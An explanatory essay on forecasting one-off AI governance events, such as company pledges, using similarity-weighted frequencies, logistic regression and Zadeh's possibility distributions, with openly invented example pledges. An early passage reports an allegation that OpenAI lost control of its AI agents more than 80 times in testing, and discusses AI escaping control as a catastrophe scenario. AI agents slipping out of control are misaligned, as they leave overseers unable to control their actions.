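Forecasters who start with different views usually converge as they update on the same record. Suppose two forecasters consider only two theories, that AI companies keep 80% of their checkable pledges or that they keep 40%. One gives the 80% theory a 10% chance, and the other gives it 90%. Each kept pledge doubles the odds on that theory, and each broken one divides them by three. After eight kept and two broken, the forecasters are at 76% and nearly 100%. After sixteen kept and four broken, they are about one percentage point apart.

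For an AI catastrophe, the likelihood ratio may stay close to one, because the theory that AI will eventually escape control and the theory that institutions will keep it safe can both predict years of more capable models without a disaster. If all the evidence so far favours the first theory by a factor of only 1.1, someone who started with a 10% probability of catastrophe moves to 11% and someone who started at 90% moves to 91%, so their estimates still depend mostly on where they started. New evidence can even increase their disagreement. When a model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may see a dangerous ability and another a better way to fix software.

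One reply is that evidence about causes can substitute for past cases. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit would not need a base rate if they saw a moon-sized rock heading towards them. Defenders of the argument answer that those astronomers agree on the physics, while the rival camps on AI catastrophe disagree about the mechanism. They recommend that the camps name an observable warning sign and agree in advance on what it would show, which is sound advice for smaller questions too.

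Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues instead that probabilities can be more or less well grounded, and that people who have to choose must work with whatever rough ones they have, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. No large statistical trials existed to settle the disagreement, but the engineers who warned against the launch were right.

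Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They disagree with Price about who bears the burden of proof. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could accept, so the burden falls on those who want restrictions. Price thinks a possible catastrophe shifts the burden to those who would dismiss it. Neither position makes the estimates more accurate. Price shows that decision-makers have to rely on some rough probability, but they shouldn't mistake it for a measured one, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give.

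The record has also grown since they wrote. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Barmann. Such incidents might one day help estimate how often larger ones will happen, as small impacts do for asteroids. But nobody knows how the frequency of incidents falls with their severity, or whether a large one would resemble a small one, so we can't make that extrapolation yet.

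Neither argument applies to most governance events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a record. Their main worry about these forecasts is how success is defined. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters gave it 96%, but the question defined a match by performance in graduate exams.

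| Event | Are there past cases? | Can evidence bring forecasters together beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a promised document by its deadline | Yes, though few are independent | Yes, as other deadlines pass |
| An AI law takes effect on its due date | Yes, including laws on other subjects | Yes |
| Congress passes the AI bill now before it | Many bills, few of them similar | Largely, from votes and negotiations |
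| A company stops development because its own policy requires it | Almost none in which the requirement applied | Partly |
| People lose control of superintelligent AI | None | Hardly at all, unless they agree on warning signs |

The pause pledge is harder to forecast than other ordinary governance events. Companies have rewritten such pledges often enough to make it doubtful that one will last, but there are almost no observed cases of a company reaching its own threshold with the pledge still in force. A forecaster can therefore use past cases to estimate the chance that the pledge survives, but has to rely on judgement about what the company would do on reaching the threshold.

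## Weighting past cases by their similarity

A forecaster who uses a reference class counts every past pledge inside it in full and ignores the rest. But the past cases she has for OpenAI's roadmap resemble it to different degrees. The Seoul frameworks resemble it closely, a promise to protect model weights resembles it a little, and an election pledge resembles it even less. She can instead keep every past case and give more weight to the ones most like the roadmap, as Gilboa and colleagues proposed for Mary's operation.

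To do this she needs a similarity function, a rule that gives each past case a number for how closely it resembles the new case. Write $s_i$ for the similarity of pledge $i$, and let $Y_i = 1$ if the company kept it and 0 if it did not. Her probability that the company keeps the new pledge is the similarity-weighted frequency:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i s_i Y_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

The estimated probability is the total similarity of the kept pledges divided by the total similarity of all the past pledges. Only the proportions matter, so doubling every similarity doesn't change the estimate.

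The plain base rate and the narrowest reference class are the two extremes of this formula. If every past case gets the same similarity, $P$ is the base rate of the whole collection. If a case gets 1 when it matches the new one on every listed attribute and 0 otherwise, $P$ is the base rate among exact matches, and there may be only two of those or none. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, in *Empirical Similarity*, describe the settings in between as accepting less similar cases in order to have more of them. This would be unnecessary with hundreds of exact matches, but no AI pledge has that many.

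Statisticians call the formula the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, after the two people who independently published it in 1964. Argenziano and Gilboa point out in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (2019) that psychologists studying how people categorize objects arrived at a very similar formula.

### Six invented pledges

Here are six invented past pledges and one new pledge that shares the roadmap's main features: it has a deadline, outsiders can check it, it costs little, and no law requires it. Cost is rated from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very expensive).

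| Pledge (invented) | Fixed deadline | Outsiders can check | Cost | Legal backing | Outcome | Similarity to new pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | no | Kept on time | 0.9 |
| B | yes | yes | 2 | yes | Kept on time | 0.6 |
| C | yes | yes | 4 | no | Late or partial | 0.8 |
| D | yes | no | 5 | yes | Late or partial | 0.4 |
| E | yes | no | 2 | no | Not kept | 0.5 |
| F | no | no | 3 | yes | Not kept | 0.3 |
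| New | yes | yes | 2 | no | ? | |

The similarities add up to 3.5, so the three probabilities are

$$\frac{0.9+0.6}{3.5} \approx 0.43, \qquad \frac{0.8+0.4}{3.5} \approx 0.34, \qquad \frac{0.5+0.3}{3.5} \approx 0.23.$$

A plain count would give each outcome one third. (Zadeh's method can use the same six similarities for a different purpose.)

The result depends a good deal on single judgements. Suppose the forecaster decides that pledge A resembles the new one less than she thought, and lowers its similarity from 0.9 to 0.5. The chance of an on-time result falls to $1.1/3.1 \approx 0.35$, and "late or partial" becomes the likeliest outcome at 0.39. In general, if the similarities add up to $S$ and she changes one of them by $\Delta$, the forecast moves by

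$$\frac{\Delta\,(Y_i - P)}{S + \Delta}.$$

Any one judgement matters less when the total is larger. With sixty cases like these instead of six, the same change to pledge A would move the forecast by less than one percentage point.

The weights also can't add information that the cases lack. A weighted set's effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases it is equivalent to. The usual formula is $(\sum s_i)^2/\sum s_i^2$, which gives about 5.3 here. With 5.3 independent cases and a rate of 43%, the 95% margin of error is about 42 percentage points, so the difference between 43% and the unweighted one third is far too small to rely on.

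### Two doctors and their records

The best-known argument for averaging past outcomes in this way, rather than combining them by some other rule, rests on a principle that Gilboa and his co-authors call the combination axiom. Under this axiom, a conclusion that follows from each of two separate sets of cases should also follow from both sets together. Suppose Mary's doctor thinks her operation is more likely to succeed than fail, and a second doctor, who reasons in the same way but has seen different patients at another hospital, agrees. Most people would find the second opinion reassuring, and under the axiom the doctors should reach the same conclusion if they pool their records.

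Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, state the rule for probabilities, under the name of concatenation. If $D$ and $E$ are two sets of records and $D \circ E$ is the two together, then

$$p(D \circ E) = \lambda\, p(D) + (1-\lambda)\, p(E)$$

for some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The pooled probability must therefore lie between the two separate ones. Suppose the first doctor's records have a total similarity to Mary of 10, of which successes make up 6, and the second's have a total of 20, of which successes make up 14. The doctors' separate answers are 60% and 70%. Together they have $20/30 \approx 67\%$, and $\lambda$ is $10/30$, the first doctor's share of the total similarity.

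Any similarity-weighted frequency obeys this rule. Billot and his co-authors proved the harder converse. If a person's probabilities obey the rule and don't depend on the order in which she lists the cases, they must be a weighted average of the probabilities she would assign after seeing each case alone. The weights are unique up to multiplying them all by the same number. She can still give recent cases more weight by including the date as an attribute. Two further assumptions turn this result into the formula above: an outcome that has never occurred gets probability zero, and each outcome keeps its probability when the outcomes are renamed.

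The proof works only if there are at least three possible outcomes, as in the table. With only two, every probability lies on a line between 0 and 1, and requiring the estimate to fall between two points on that line is too weak a condition to single out one formula. For yes/no questions such as the one about the roadmap, Gilboa and colleagues derive the same average from different axioms. One axiom is that when past cases all have the same attributes, the best estimate is the simple average of their outcomes.

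The formula gives a probability of 0 to any outcome that has never occurred in the collection, which is a problem when the collection is small. None of the six invented companies withdrew its pledge, so the formula gives withdrawal no chance, although real companies have withdrawn pledges. With only one past case, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 1, however little the case resembles the new one. Billot and colleagues call this "quite extreme" and intend the formula for collections that are large, but not large enough to contain many exact matches. A forecaster with fewer cases can also use partial pooling here. If the only past pledge has a similarity of 0.9 and the company kept it, adding a broad rate of 50% that counts as two cases gives $(2 \times 0.5 + 0.9)/(2 + 0.9) \approx 0.66$ instead of 1.

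### Learning the similarities from the record

The theorem shows that a consistent person behaves as if she had a similarity function, but it doesn't determine which one she should use. If she picks it by intuition, she has only replaced an argument about reference classes with an argument about similarities. Gilboa and his co-authors therefore propose estimating the function from past cases and call the result the empirical similarity.

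The first step is to measure how far apart two cases are. Each attribute $j$ gets a weight $w_j$ for how much it matters, and the distance between cases $x$ and $x'$ is

$$d_w(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)^2}.$$

Similarity then decays exponentially with distance:

$$s_w(x, x') = e^{-d_w(x, x')}.$$

Similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as cases differ more. If every weight is zero, all cases are equally similar and the formula gives the base rate, whereas if every weight is very large, only exact matches affect the result.

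The similarities in the table come from this rule, with yes as 1, no as 0, and invented weights of 0.70 for a deadline, 0.48 for outside checking, 0.26 for legal backing and 0.012 for cost. The weight for cost is small because cost can differ by up to four points, which becomes sixteen when squared. Pledge B differs from the new one only in having legal backing, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.26} \approx 0.51$ and its similarity is $e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$. Pledge D differs on checking, on legal backing and by three points of cost, so its distance is $\sqrt{0.48 + 0.26 + 9 \times 0.012} \approx 0.92$ and its similarity is about 0.40.

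To choose the weights from data, the forecaster takes each past pledge in turn, pretends not to know its outcome, and forecasts it from the others. Write $P_{-i}$ for that forecast. She then looks for the weights that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\text{SSE}(w) = \sum_i (P_{-i} - Y_i)^2.$$

Statisticians call this leave-one-out cross-validation. Dividing the sum by the number of cases gives a Brier score, so she is choosing the similarity function that would have best forecast the past cases.

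Gilboa and colleagues consider the result objective in the same way as ordinary statistics. Mary needs a statistician to choose the form of the function and the measure of error, but she doesn't need a physician's opinion, and a new doctor would get the same answer as an experienced one. This claim needs some qualification for pledges, because someone has to decide which attributes to list and whether to rate the burden of keeping a promise as 2 or 4. Two people coding the same pledges may disagree, as the scorers of the White House pledges did on a quarter of their scores.

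### What goes wrong with a dozen cases

The six invented pledges show how the search for weights can fail. On the yes/no question of whether the company kept its pledge on time, equal similarities give a leave-one-out Brier score of 0.32, and the weights behind the table give 0.31, which is hardly better. Both are worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Equal similarities produce the base rate, which does badly here because leaving out a kept pledge lowers the rate used to forecast that pledge.

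The search finds that weights of 200 for outside checking, 100 for cost and zero for the other two attributes bring the score down to 0.0003, an almost perfect fit. With weights this large, the forecast for each pledge is effectively the outcome of its nearest neighbour, and these weights happen to give every pledge a nearest neighbour with the same outcome. The new pledge matches B on both attributes, and the company kept B on time, so the forecast jumps from 43% to more than 99.9%. That confidence rests only on one similar case and a search that adjusted four weights to fit six outcomes.

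This is overfitting, and it could easily happen with a dozen cases too. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that the danger is smaller than in regression, because attributes only determine which other outcomes to average and can't predict an outcome directly. If the record consists of one kept pledge and one broken pledge, a forecaster who predicts each from the other will get both wrong, however many attributes she adds. But the six pledges show how quickly this protection disappears once each outcome has occurred more than once.

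Their main results show that when cases are plentiful, attributes are few and the outcome does depend on those attributes, people who search for the best similarity function will almost certainly rely on the same attributes and make similar predictions. But when there are many attributes relative to the number of cases, the record will very probably support several functions about equally well, each relying on different attributes. They contrast the boiling point of water, which anyone can test repeatedly, with the success of a revolution, and pledges are much closer to the revolution. One analyst might explain the record by cost and checking, and another by the company's size and the publicity around the promise, and the data would not be enough to tell which of them was right. Finding the best function also becomes computationally hard as attributes multiply (the problem is NP-complete),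 though with four attributes a laptop can try many combinations.

One remedy, used by Argenziano and Gilboa, is to apply a fixed penalty for each attribute with a positive weight. For the six pledges, the penalty would have to exceed 0.16 per attribute before the plain base rate beat the near-perfect fit, and six cases are too few to tell whether 0.16 is reasonable. More sophisticated testing probably won't help much either. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reports that leave-one-out cross-validation gave a steadier estimate of the Brier score than splitting the data into two, five or ten parts, but its smallest simulated sample had 250 cases.

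With only a dozen pledges, the forecaster is better off choosing two or three attributes and their weights before she looks at the outcomes. She can then repeat the calculation with each weight halved and doubled, and report the range. She can no longer claim much objectivity, but she avoids treating a coincidental pattern as a real one.

### Learning breaks the axiom

Even with plenty of data, learning the similarity function conflicts with the argument for using it. Suppose two forecasters have separate archives of ten past pledges each, and both want to forecast whether a company will keep a new pledge that outsiders can't check. In each archive, companies kept six of seven checkable pledges and one of three uncheckable ones.

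Each forecaster notices the gap between checkable and uncheckable pledges, but with so few cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Both therefore ignore it, treat all ten of their pledges alike, and estimate a 70% chance that the new pledge will be kept. When they pool their archives, companies have kept 12 of 14 checkable pledges and two of six uncheckable ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so they conclude that checking matters, look only at the uncheckable pledges, and lower their estimate to 33%. This violates the combination axiom, because each archive alone made success more likely than failure, but the two together made it less likely.

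The forecasters acted reasonably, so the axiom is at fault in this situation. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who follows their advice to learn the similarity function will violate the axiom that justified the formula. They suggest updating the function only at certain times and applying the axiom in between, but admit that this is "rather awkward". Argenziano and Gilboa defend much the same idea, arguing that the axiom holds approximately because people make predictions all the time but revise their similarity judgments only occasionally.

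That defence is weakest when one event changes how people interpret the whole record. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, argue that precedents do this. If California fined a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the fine would add one case to the record and also lead forecasters to give more weight to legal backing in every earlier case. O'Callaghan (2019), in *Second-order Inductive Inference*, extends the theory to forecasters with little experience. His "prudent" forecaster checks in advance that her rankings of what is likely could be extended to a new type of case without contradiction. This check keeps her rankings consistent, but it doesn't show how similar the new type of case will turn out to be.

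### Trends

The formula also can't extend a trend beyond the rates already observed, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. Gilboa and his co-authors give an example with one attribute, $x$, and many past cases at each value. The event happened in 10% of cases with $x = 1$, 20% with $x = 2$, 30% with $x = 3$ and 40% with $x = 4$. The natural forecast for a new case with $x = 5$ is 50%. With equal numbers of cases at each value and a weight of 1, the formula gives 35%. Larger weights bring the forecast closer to 40%, but never above it.

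The combination axiom is again responsible. In *Empirical Similarity*, the same economists describe five observations that lie exactly on a line, from (1, 1) to (5, 5), and ask for the value at 6. Each observation on its own makes 5 seem likelier than 6, so the axiom requires 5 to remain likelier given all five, even though together they form a line that points to 6.

For pledges, $x$ might be the year. If the share of companies keeping some type of promise had fallen from 80% to 60% to 40% over three years, the formula could not give a forecast below 40% for the fourth. Adding the date as an attribute moves the forecast towards the latest rate but not beyond it. A common fix is to fit a straight line to the cases, still weighted by similarity, instead of averaging them. *Fast Kernel Smoothing in R with Applications to Projection Pursuit* (2020) reports that this local-linear version has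 considerably less bias at the extremes. It would give exactly 50% in the earlier example, but at $x = 11$ it would give 110%, so a forecaster who uses it has to decide where the trend stops.

### Logistic regression as an alternative

Medical researchers usually handle problems like Mary's with logistic regression, which assumes that the attributes add up to a score and converts the score into a probability:

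$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_m x_m)}}.$$

A computer finds the coefficients $b$ that best fit the past cases. Logistic regression can follow a trend because the score can keep rising, and it never produces a probability like 110% because the formula converts every score to a number between 0 and 1. In the example above, it gives about 55% at $x = 5$.

Logistic regression requires an assumption about how attributes affect the outcome. A standard model adds up their separate effects, so it would miss a pattern in which a deadline helps only if outsiders can check the pledge, unless the analyst included that combination. Similarity weighting doesn't need this assumption, because cases that share both features count for more. Gilboa and colleagues also argue that their formula naturally extends counting and can therefore define probability, whereas logistic regression is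 only a tool for prediction. That distinction may matter to philosophers, but it matters little to a forecaster judged by Brier score.

With very few cases, logistic regression fails in much the same way as learned similarities. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, explain that models built on small samples give predictions that are too extreme, and that estimation breaks down when some combination of attributes perfectly separates the two outcomes. The six invented pledges can be separated in this way. If each pledge scores 3 for outside checking, minus its cost, the two pledges kept on time score 2 and 1, and the other four score −1 or less. The standard method then pushes the coefficients towards infinity and gives the new pledge, which also scores 1, a probability close to 100%. Firth's correction keeps the estimates finite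 by penalising extreme coefficients, and van Smeden and colleagues found that it removed most of the bias in their simulations.

Medical studies suggest how much data would be enough. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* calculates that its logistic model, with three predictors, needed at least 119 patients. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* uses 300 patients, 21 of whom died, as its example of a small sample for seven predictors. The Seoul pledge provides only sixteen cases, and they aren't fully independent.

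### Does judging similarity help?

Few studies have tested similarity-based forecasts of one-off decisions. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water. The experts did not know how the conflicts had ended. Some chose the most likely outcome from a list of three to six. Others described similar past cases, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one on the list. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

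The experts' unaided forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Forecasts from rated cases were right 46% of the time and did better than unaided forecasts in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. The study did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and it counted experts who could think of no similar case as unaided, so part of the difference may come from which experts were in each group. Its rule also copied the outcome of one case instead of averaging several, which puts it near the narrow extreme of the similarity formula.

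Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, came closer to testing the formula itself. Their method, which combines a reference class with judgements of similarity, forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In a second test, on private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few cases the investor already knew. This suggests that rating the similarity of only the pledges that come to mind is risky, since pledges often become famous because a company broke them.

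Picking the right outcome is also easier than estimating its probability well. Green (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, returned to the conflict data and derived probabilities from the cases the experts had judged similar. The resulting forecasts were no more skilful than forecasts that named one outcome. A forecaster who gets 43% from similarity weighting therefore has some reason to think it led her to the right cases, but little reason to prefer 43% to 35% or 50%.

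## Zadeh's possibility distributions

A forecaster who gets 43% from similarity weighting has to state a probability even if her past cases barely support one. Possibility theory lets her record how compatible each outcome is with what she knows, without having to say how likely it is.

Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978) illustrates the difference between possibility and probability with the statement "Hans ate X eggs for breakfast". The possibility of a number is how easily Hans could eat that many eggs, and its probability is the chance that he does.

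| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The possibility that Hans eats three eggs is 1, because he could easily do so, but the probability is only 0.1, because he usually eats two. The probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the one for three eggs would mean lowering the probability of some other number. The possibilities have no required total, and here they add up to 6.

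A set of such numbers, one for each outcome, is a possibility distribution. The numbers often don't measure ease in the literal sense. In another of Zadeh's examples, we know only that John is young. The age of 28 fits the word "young" to a degree of about 0.7, so the possibility that John is 28 is also about 0.7. Companies' statements are often vague in the same way. If OpenAI said its roadmap would appear "around the end of the year", a forecaster might give 31 December a possibility of 1, 10 January 0.7 and 1 March 0.1. These invented numbers describe how well each date fits the phrase, and she could choose them without any opinion about how punctual OpenAI is.

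### Possibility and necessity

The possibility of an event is the highest possibility among the outcomes that would make it true:

$$\Pi(A) = \max_{u \in A} \pi(u).$$

For example, the possibility that Hans eats six or more eggs is the largest of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.6. We would add probabilities instead of taking the largest.

Possibility has a partner called necessity. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, define it as one minus the possibility of the opposite:

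$$N(A) = 1 - \Pi(\text{not } A).$$

Possibility measures how compatible an event is with what the forecaster knows, and necessity measures how strongly her knowledge implies it. An event's necessity is one minus the possibility of its opposite. The possibility that Hans eats seven or more eggs is 0.4, so the necessity that he eats at most six is 0.6.

Someone who knows nothing gives every outcome a possibility of 1. An event's possibility is the maximum of its outcomes' possibilities, so any event that could go either way has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, however she divides up the outcomes. This avoids the problem with counting equal cases, where the probability depends on how the outcomes are divided.

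Zadeh connected possibility and probability only loosely. An impossible event is bound to be improbable, and making an event less possible tends to make it less probable, but an improbable event may be perfectly possible. He measured how well the two distributions fit together by multiplying each outcome's possibility by its probability and adding the results:

$$\gamma = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i.$$

For Hans, the degree of consistency is $0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1$, the highest possible value. Suppose a friend bets Hans that he can't eat eight eggs, which gives him a 50% chance of eating eight and a 50% chance of eating his usual two. The degree of consistency falls to $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. On Zadeh's account this is a poorer fit but not a contradiction, because Zadeh meant his consistency principle as an approximation rather than a precise law.

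### Possibility as a limit on probability

Dubois and Prade use a stricter rule. Whatever is probable must be possible to at least the same degree, and whatever is necessary must be probable to at least the same degree:

$$N(A) \le P(A) \le \Pi(A).$$

A possibility distribution represents every probability distribution that stays within these limits. The probabilities for Hans's ordinary breakfasts do, but those for the bet do not, because eating eight eggs has a probability of 0.5 and a possibility of only 0.2. So how easily someone could do something is not a reliable upper limit on how likely he is to do it. A forecaster who uses the stricter rule must choose her possibilities as upper limits on probability from the start. At least one outcome must also have a possibility of 1, because one of them has to happen.

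For de Finetti's one-dollar ticket, the two limits are separate buying and selling prices. A person pays at most $N(A)$ for the ticket, sells it for no less than $\Pi(A)$, and declines to trade between those prices. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, also treats possibility as a special kind of upper probability. He rejects what he calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision", the assumption that a person should always have a single price for both sides of a bet. For example, if you know only that an urn contains coloured balls, he thinks it is inappropriate to assign a precise probability to the first ball being red.

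### Possibilities from similar cases

The numbers for a pledge can come from past cases, using the method in Zadeh's (2014) *A note on similarity-based definitions of possibility and probability*. His example is estimating the age of a woman called Vera. Someone who doesn't know her age can list people whose ages they do know, rate how closely each resembles Vera in such things as education, job and children's ages, and leave out anyone whose similarity falls below a chosen threshold. The possibility that Vera is 45 is then the similarity rating of the 45-year-old on the list who most resembles her. The probability is again the similarity-weighted frequency, which is the 45-year-olds' share of the total similarity.

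If case $j$ has similarity $s_j$ and outcome $a_j$, the possibility $q_k$ of outcome $k$ is

$$q_k = \max_{j:\,a_j = k} s_j.$$

We already have similarities for the six invented pledges, so we can calculate both numbers. The stricter rule also requires dividing the possibilities by the largest, 0.9, so that one outcome has a possibility of 1.

| Outcome | Similarities of past cases | Possibility | Rescaled | Necessity | Probability |
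|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Late or partial | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Not kept | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.23 |

The necessity of "kept on time" is one minus the larger of 0.89 and 0.56, or 0.11. On the stricter reading, the probability that the company keeps the new pledge on time is therefore between 0.11 and 1, and the probability that it doesn't keep the pledge at all is between 0 and 0.56. These intervals are far too wide for an official to use in deciding whether to prepare a fallback for a missing roadmap, but unlike the figure of 43%, they reflect how little six cases can show.

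Only the most similar case for each outcome affects these possibilities, so removing pledges B, D and F would not change them. This makes the result sensitive to a single judgement, as the weighted frequency was. If the forecaster lowers pledge A's similarity from 0.9 to 0.5, the highest similarities for the three outcomes become 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The interval for "kept on time" then moves from 0.11–1 to 0–0.75, while the probability falls from 0.43 to 0.35.

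Ruspini (2013), in *Possibility as Similarity*, gives a rationale in logic for taking the single closest case. He considers every scenario that the evidence leaves open and measures how close each one is to a scenario in which the event happens. The highest score is the event's possibility and the lowest is its necessity. On this view, possibility measures resemblance rather than frequency, so a hundred equally similar cases give the same possibility as one.

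### Two problems with the intervals

For a yes/no event, the interval always starts at 0 or ends at 1, because either "yes" or "no" must have a possibility of 1. If "yes" has it, the interval for "yes" runs from $1 - \pi(\text{no})$ to 1, and if "no" has it, the interval runs from 0 to $\pi(\text{yes})$. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a roadmap by the deadline is between 40% and 60% can't express this with a possibility distribution and has to widen the interval to 40–100% or 0–60%. The range of 63% to 83% for the roadmap, from combining two reference classes, has the same problem.

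This weakens one of the arguments for the method. Dubois and Prade criticise single probabilities because someone who knows nothing about an event and someone who knows it is purely random will both bet at even odds. But a possibility distribution that treats heads and tails alike must give both a possibility of 1, so it can't distinguish a fair coin from an unknown one either. Stating the interval directly does distinguish them, because it is 50–50% for the fair coin and 0–100% for the unknown one.

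The other problem is that Zadeh's two definitions from 2014 can contradict the stricter rule. Suppose that one past pledge is identical to the new one, with a similarity of 1, and the company kept it. Ten other pledges each have a similarity of 0.5, and the companies broke them all. The possibility and probability of a broken pledge are

$$q = 0.5, \qquad p = \frac{10 \times 0.5}{1 + 10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83.$$

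The probability is well above what should be its upper limit, and fewer than ten cases can cause this. With $m$ broken pledges of similarity $s$ against one kept pledge of similarity 1, the rule fails whenever $m > 1/(1-s)$, so three cases are enough when $s$ is 0.5. The six-pledge table obeys the rule, but it wouldn't if there were ten pledges like E instead of one. The probability of "not kept" would then be 0.66, while its rescaled possibility would still be 0.56.

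The definitions conflict because extra cases raise the sum of similarities but not the maximum. Zadeh did not claim that they were consistent, and wrote that the connection between his similarity-based possibility and possibility theory needed further exploration. A forecaster should therefore not treat the highest similarity as a limit on probability. The interval of 0.11 to 1 above depends on an assumption that the definitions don't guarantee.

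She can avoid the contradiction by starting from the probabilities. Dubois and Prade describe a safe conversion, in which an outcome's possibility is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the less likely outcomes. For the six pledges this gives $1$, $0.34 + 0.23 = 0.57$ and $0.23$, so "kept on time" has an interval of 0.43 to 1. Dividing each probability by the largest instead can break the rule. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become possibilities of 1, 0.33 and 0.33, so the possibility of getting either the second or third outcome is 0.33, which is less than its probability of 0.4. The safe conversion loses information and adds none, however, because it replaces a forecast of 43% with "43% or more".

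### Partial compliance

The method is more useful when an outcome is a matter of degree. A fuzzy event is an event with a vague boundary, which outcomes can satisfy to a degree between 0 and 1. "The company largely complied" is an example. Suppose the forecaster decides that keeping a pledge on time satisfies this description fully, keeping it late or in part satisfies it to degree 0.6, and not keeping it doesn't satisfy it at all. Zadeh defines the probability of a fuzzy event as the sum of the outcomes' probabilities, each multiplied by its degree:

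$$P(\text{largely complied}) = 1 \times 0.43 + 0.6 \times 0.34 + 0 \times 0.23 \approx 0.63.$$

(When he applies this to whether Vera is middle-aged, the printed formula has the possibilities $q$ where the probabilities $p$ belong. This must be a slip, because using the possibilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 here would give a "probability" of 1.38.)

To find the possibility of a fuzzy event, Zadeh takes the lower of each outcome's possibility and the degree to which it belongs to the event, then the highest of these values. For "largely complied" this is 1, because full compliance is fully possible. The stricter rule instead gives a range for the event's probability. In the worst case, the bad outcomes get as much probability as the limits allow: 0.56 for "not kept" and 0.33 for "late or partial", which leaves 0.11 for "kept on time". This gives $0.11 + 0.6 \times 0.33 \approx 0.31$, so the probability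 of "largely complied" lies between 0.31 and 1.

Using degrees of success makes an estimate less sensitive to where someone draws the line between success and failure. The success rate for the Seoul pledge was 63% or 38%, depending on whether the four companies whose frameworks apparently fell short counted as successes. Giving each of those four a degree of 0.6 produces an average of $(6 + 4 \times 0.6)/16 \approx 53\%$. Raising the degree to 0.8 increases the average only to about 58%.

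The drawback is that 0.63 is now an expected degree of compliance rather than the chance that something will happen. It could mean that the company will almost certainly do a bit more than half of what it promised, or that it has a 63% chance of doing everything and a 37% chance of doing nothing. The difference matters to an auditor who needs a complete document. The G7 compliance scores are ambiguous in the same way. People also have to agree on the degrees before they see the outcome, or they will argue about whether late publication was worth 0.6 or 0.3 instead of whether it counted.

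### Ranges from an expert

Possibility distributions suit an expert who can give ranges but not a complete set of probabilities. Suppose an expert is 50% sure that between 60% and 70% of an accord's signatories will comply, and 90% sure that the share will be between 40% and 85%. She has not said how likely each figure within those ranges is.

Dubois and Prade turn such statements into a distribution by treating each level of confidence as a minimum probability. If she is at least 50% sure of a range, everything outside it can have a probability of at most 50%, and therefore gets a possibility of 0.5. If several ranges exclude a value, the lowest limit applies. Write $I_i(u) = 1$ if the share $u$ is inside range $i$ and 0 if it is outside, and write $\lambda_i$ for her confidence in that range. Then

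$$\pi(u) = \min_i \max\bigl(I_i(u),\, 1 - \lambda_i\bigr).$$

Shares between 60% and 70% get a possibility of 1. The rest of the wider range gets 0.5, and shares below 40% or above 85% get 0.1. A graph of this distribution looks like two staircases that meet at a landing. It gives these limits on the probability of various results:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
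| At least 40% of signatories comply | 0.9 | 1 |
| At least half comply | 0.5 | 1 |
| More than 70% comply | 0 | 0.5 |
| More than 85% comply | 0 | 0.1 |

With sixteen signatories, the last row means there is at most a 10% chance that fourteen or more will comply. That is a useful forecast, and it follows directly from what the expert said. To get a single probability that at least half will comply, someone would have to add an assumption she didn't make. Spreading her belief evenly within each band, for example, gives 81%.

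She can tighten the limits by adding a most likely value. Suppose she thinks that 65% is the most likely share, that other shares become less likely the further they are from it, and that the share must lie between 40% and 85%. Dubois and Prade recommend a triangle, in which possibility rises in a straight line from 0 at 40% to 1 at 65% and falls in a straight line to 0 at 85%. The possibility at 50% is $10/25 = 0.4$, so there is at most a 40% chance that fewer than half the signatories comply. This limit holds for every probability distribution within the range that has a single peak at 65%.

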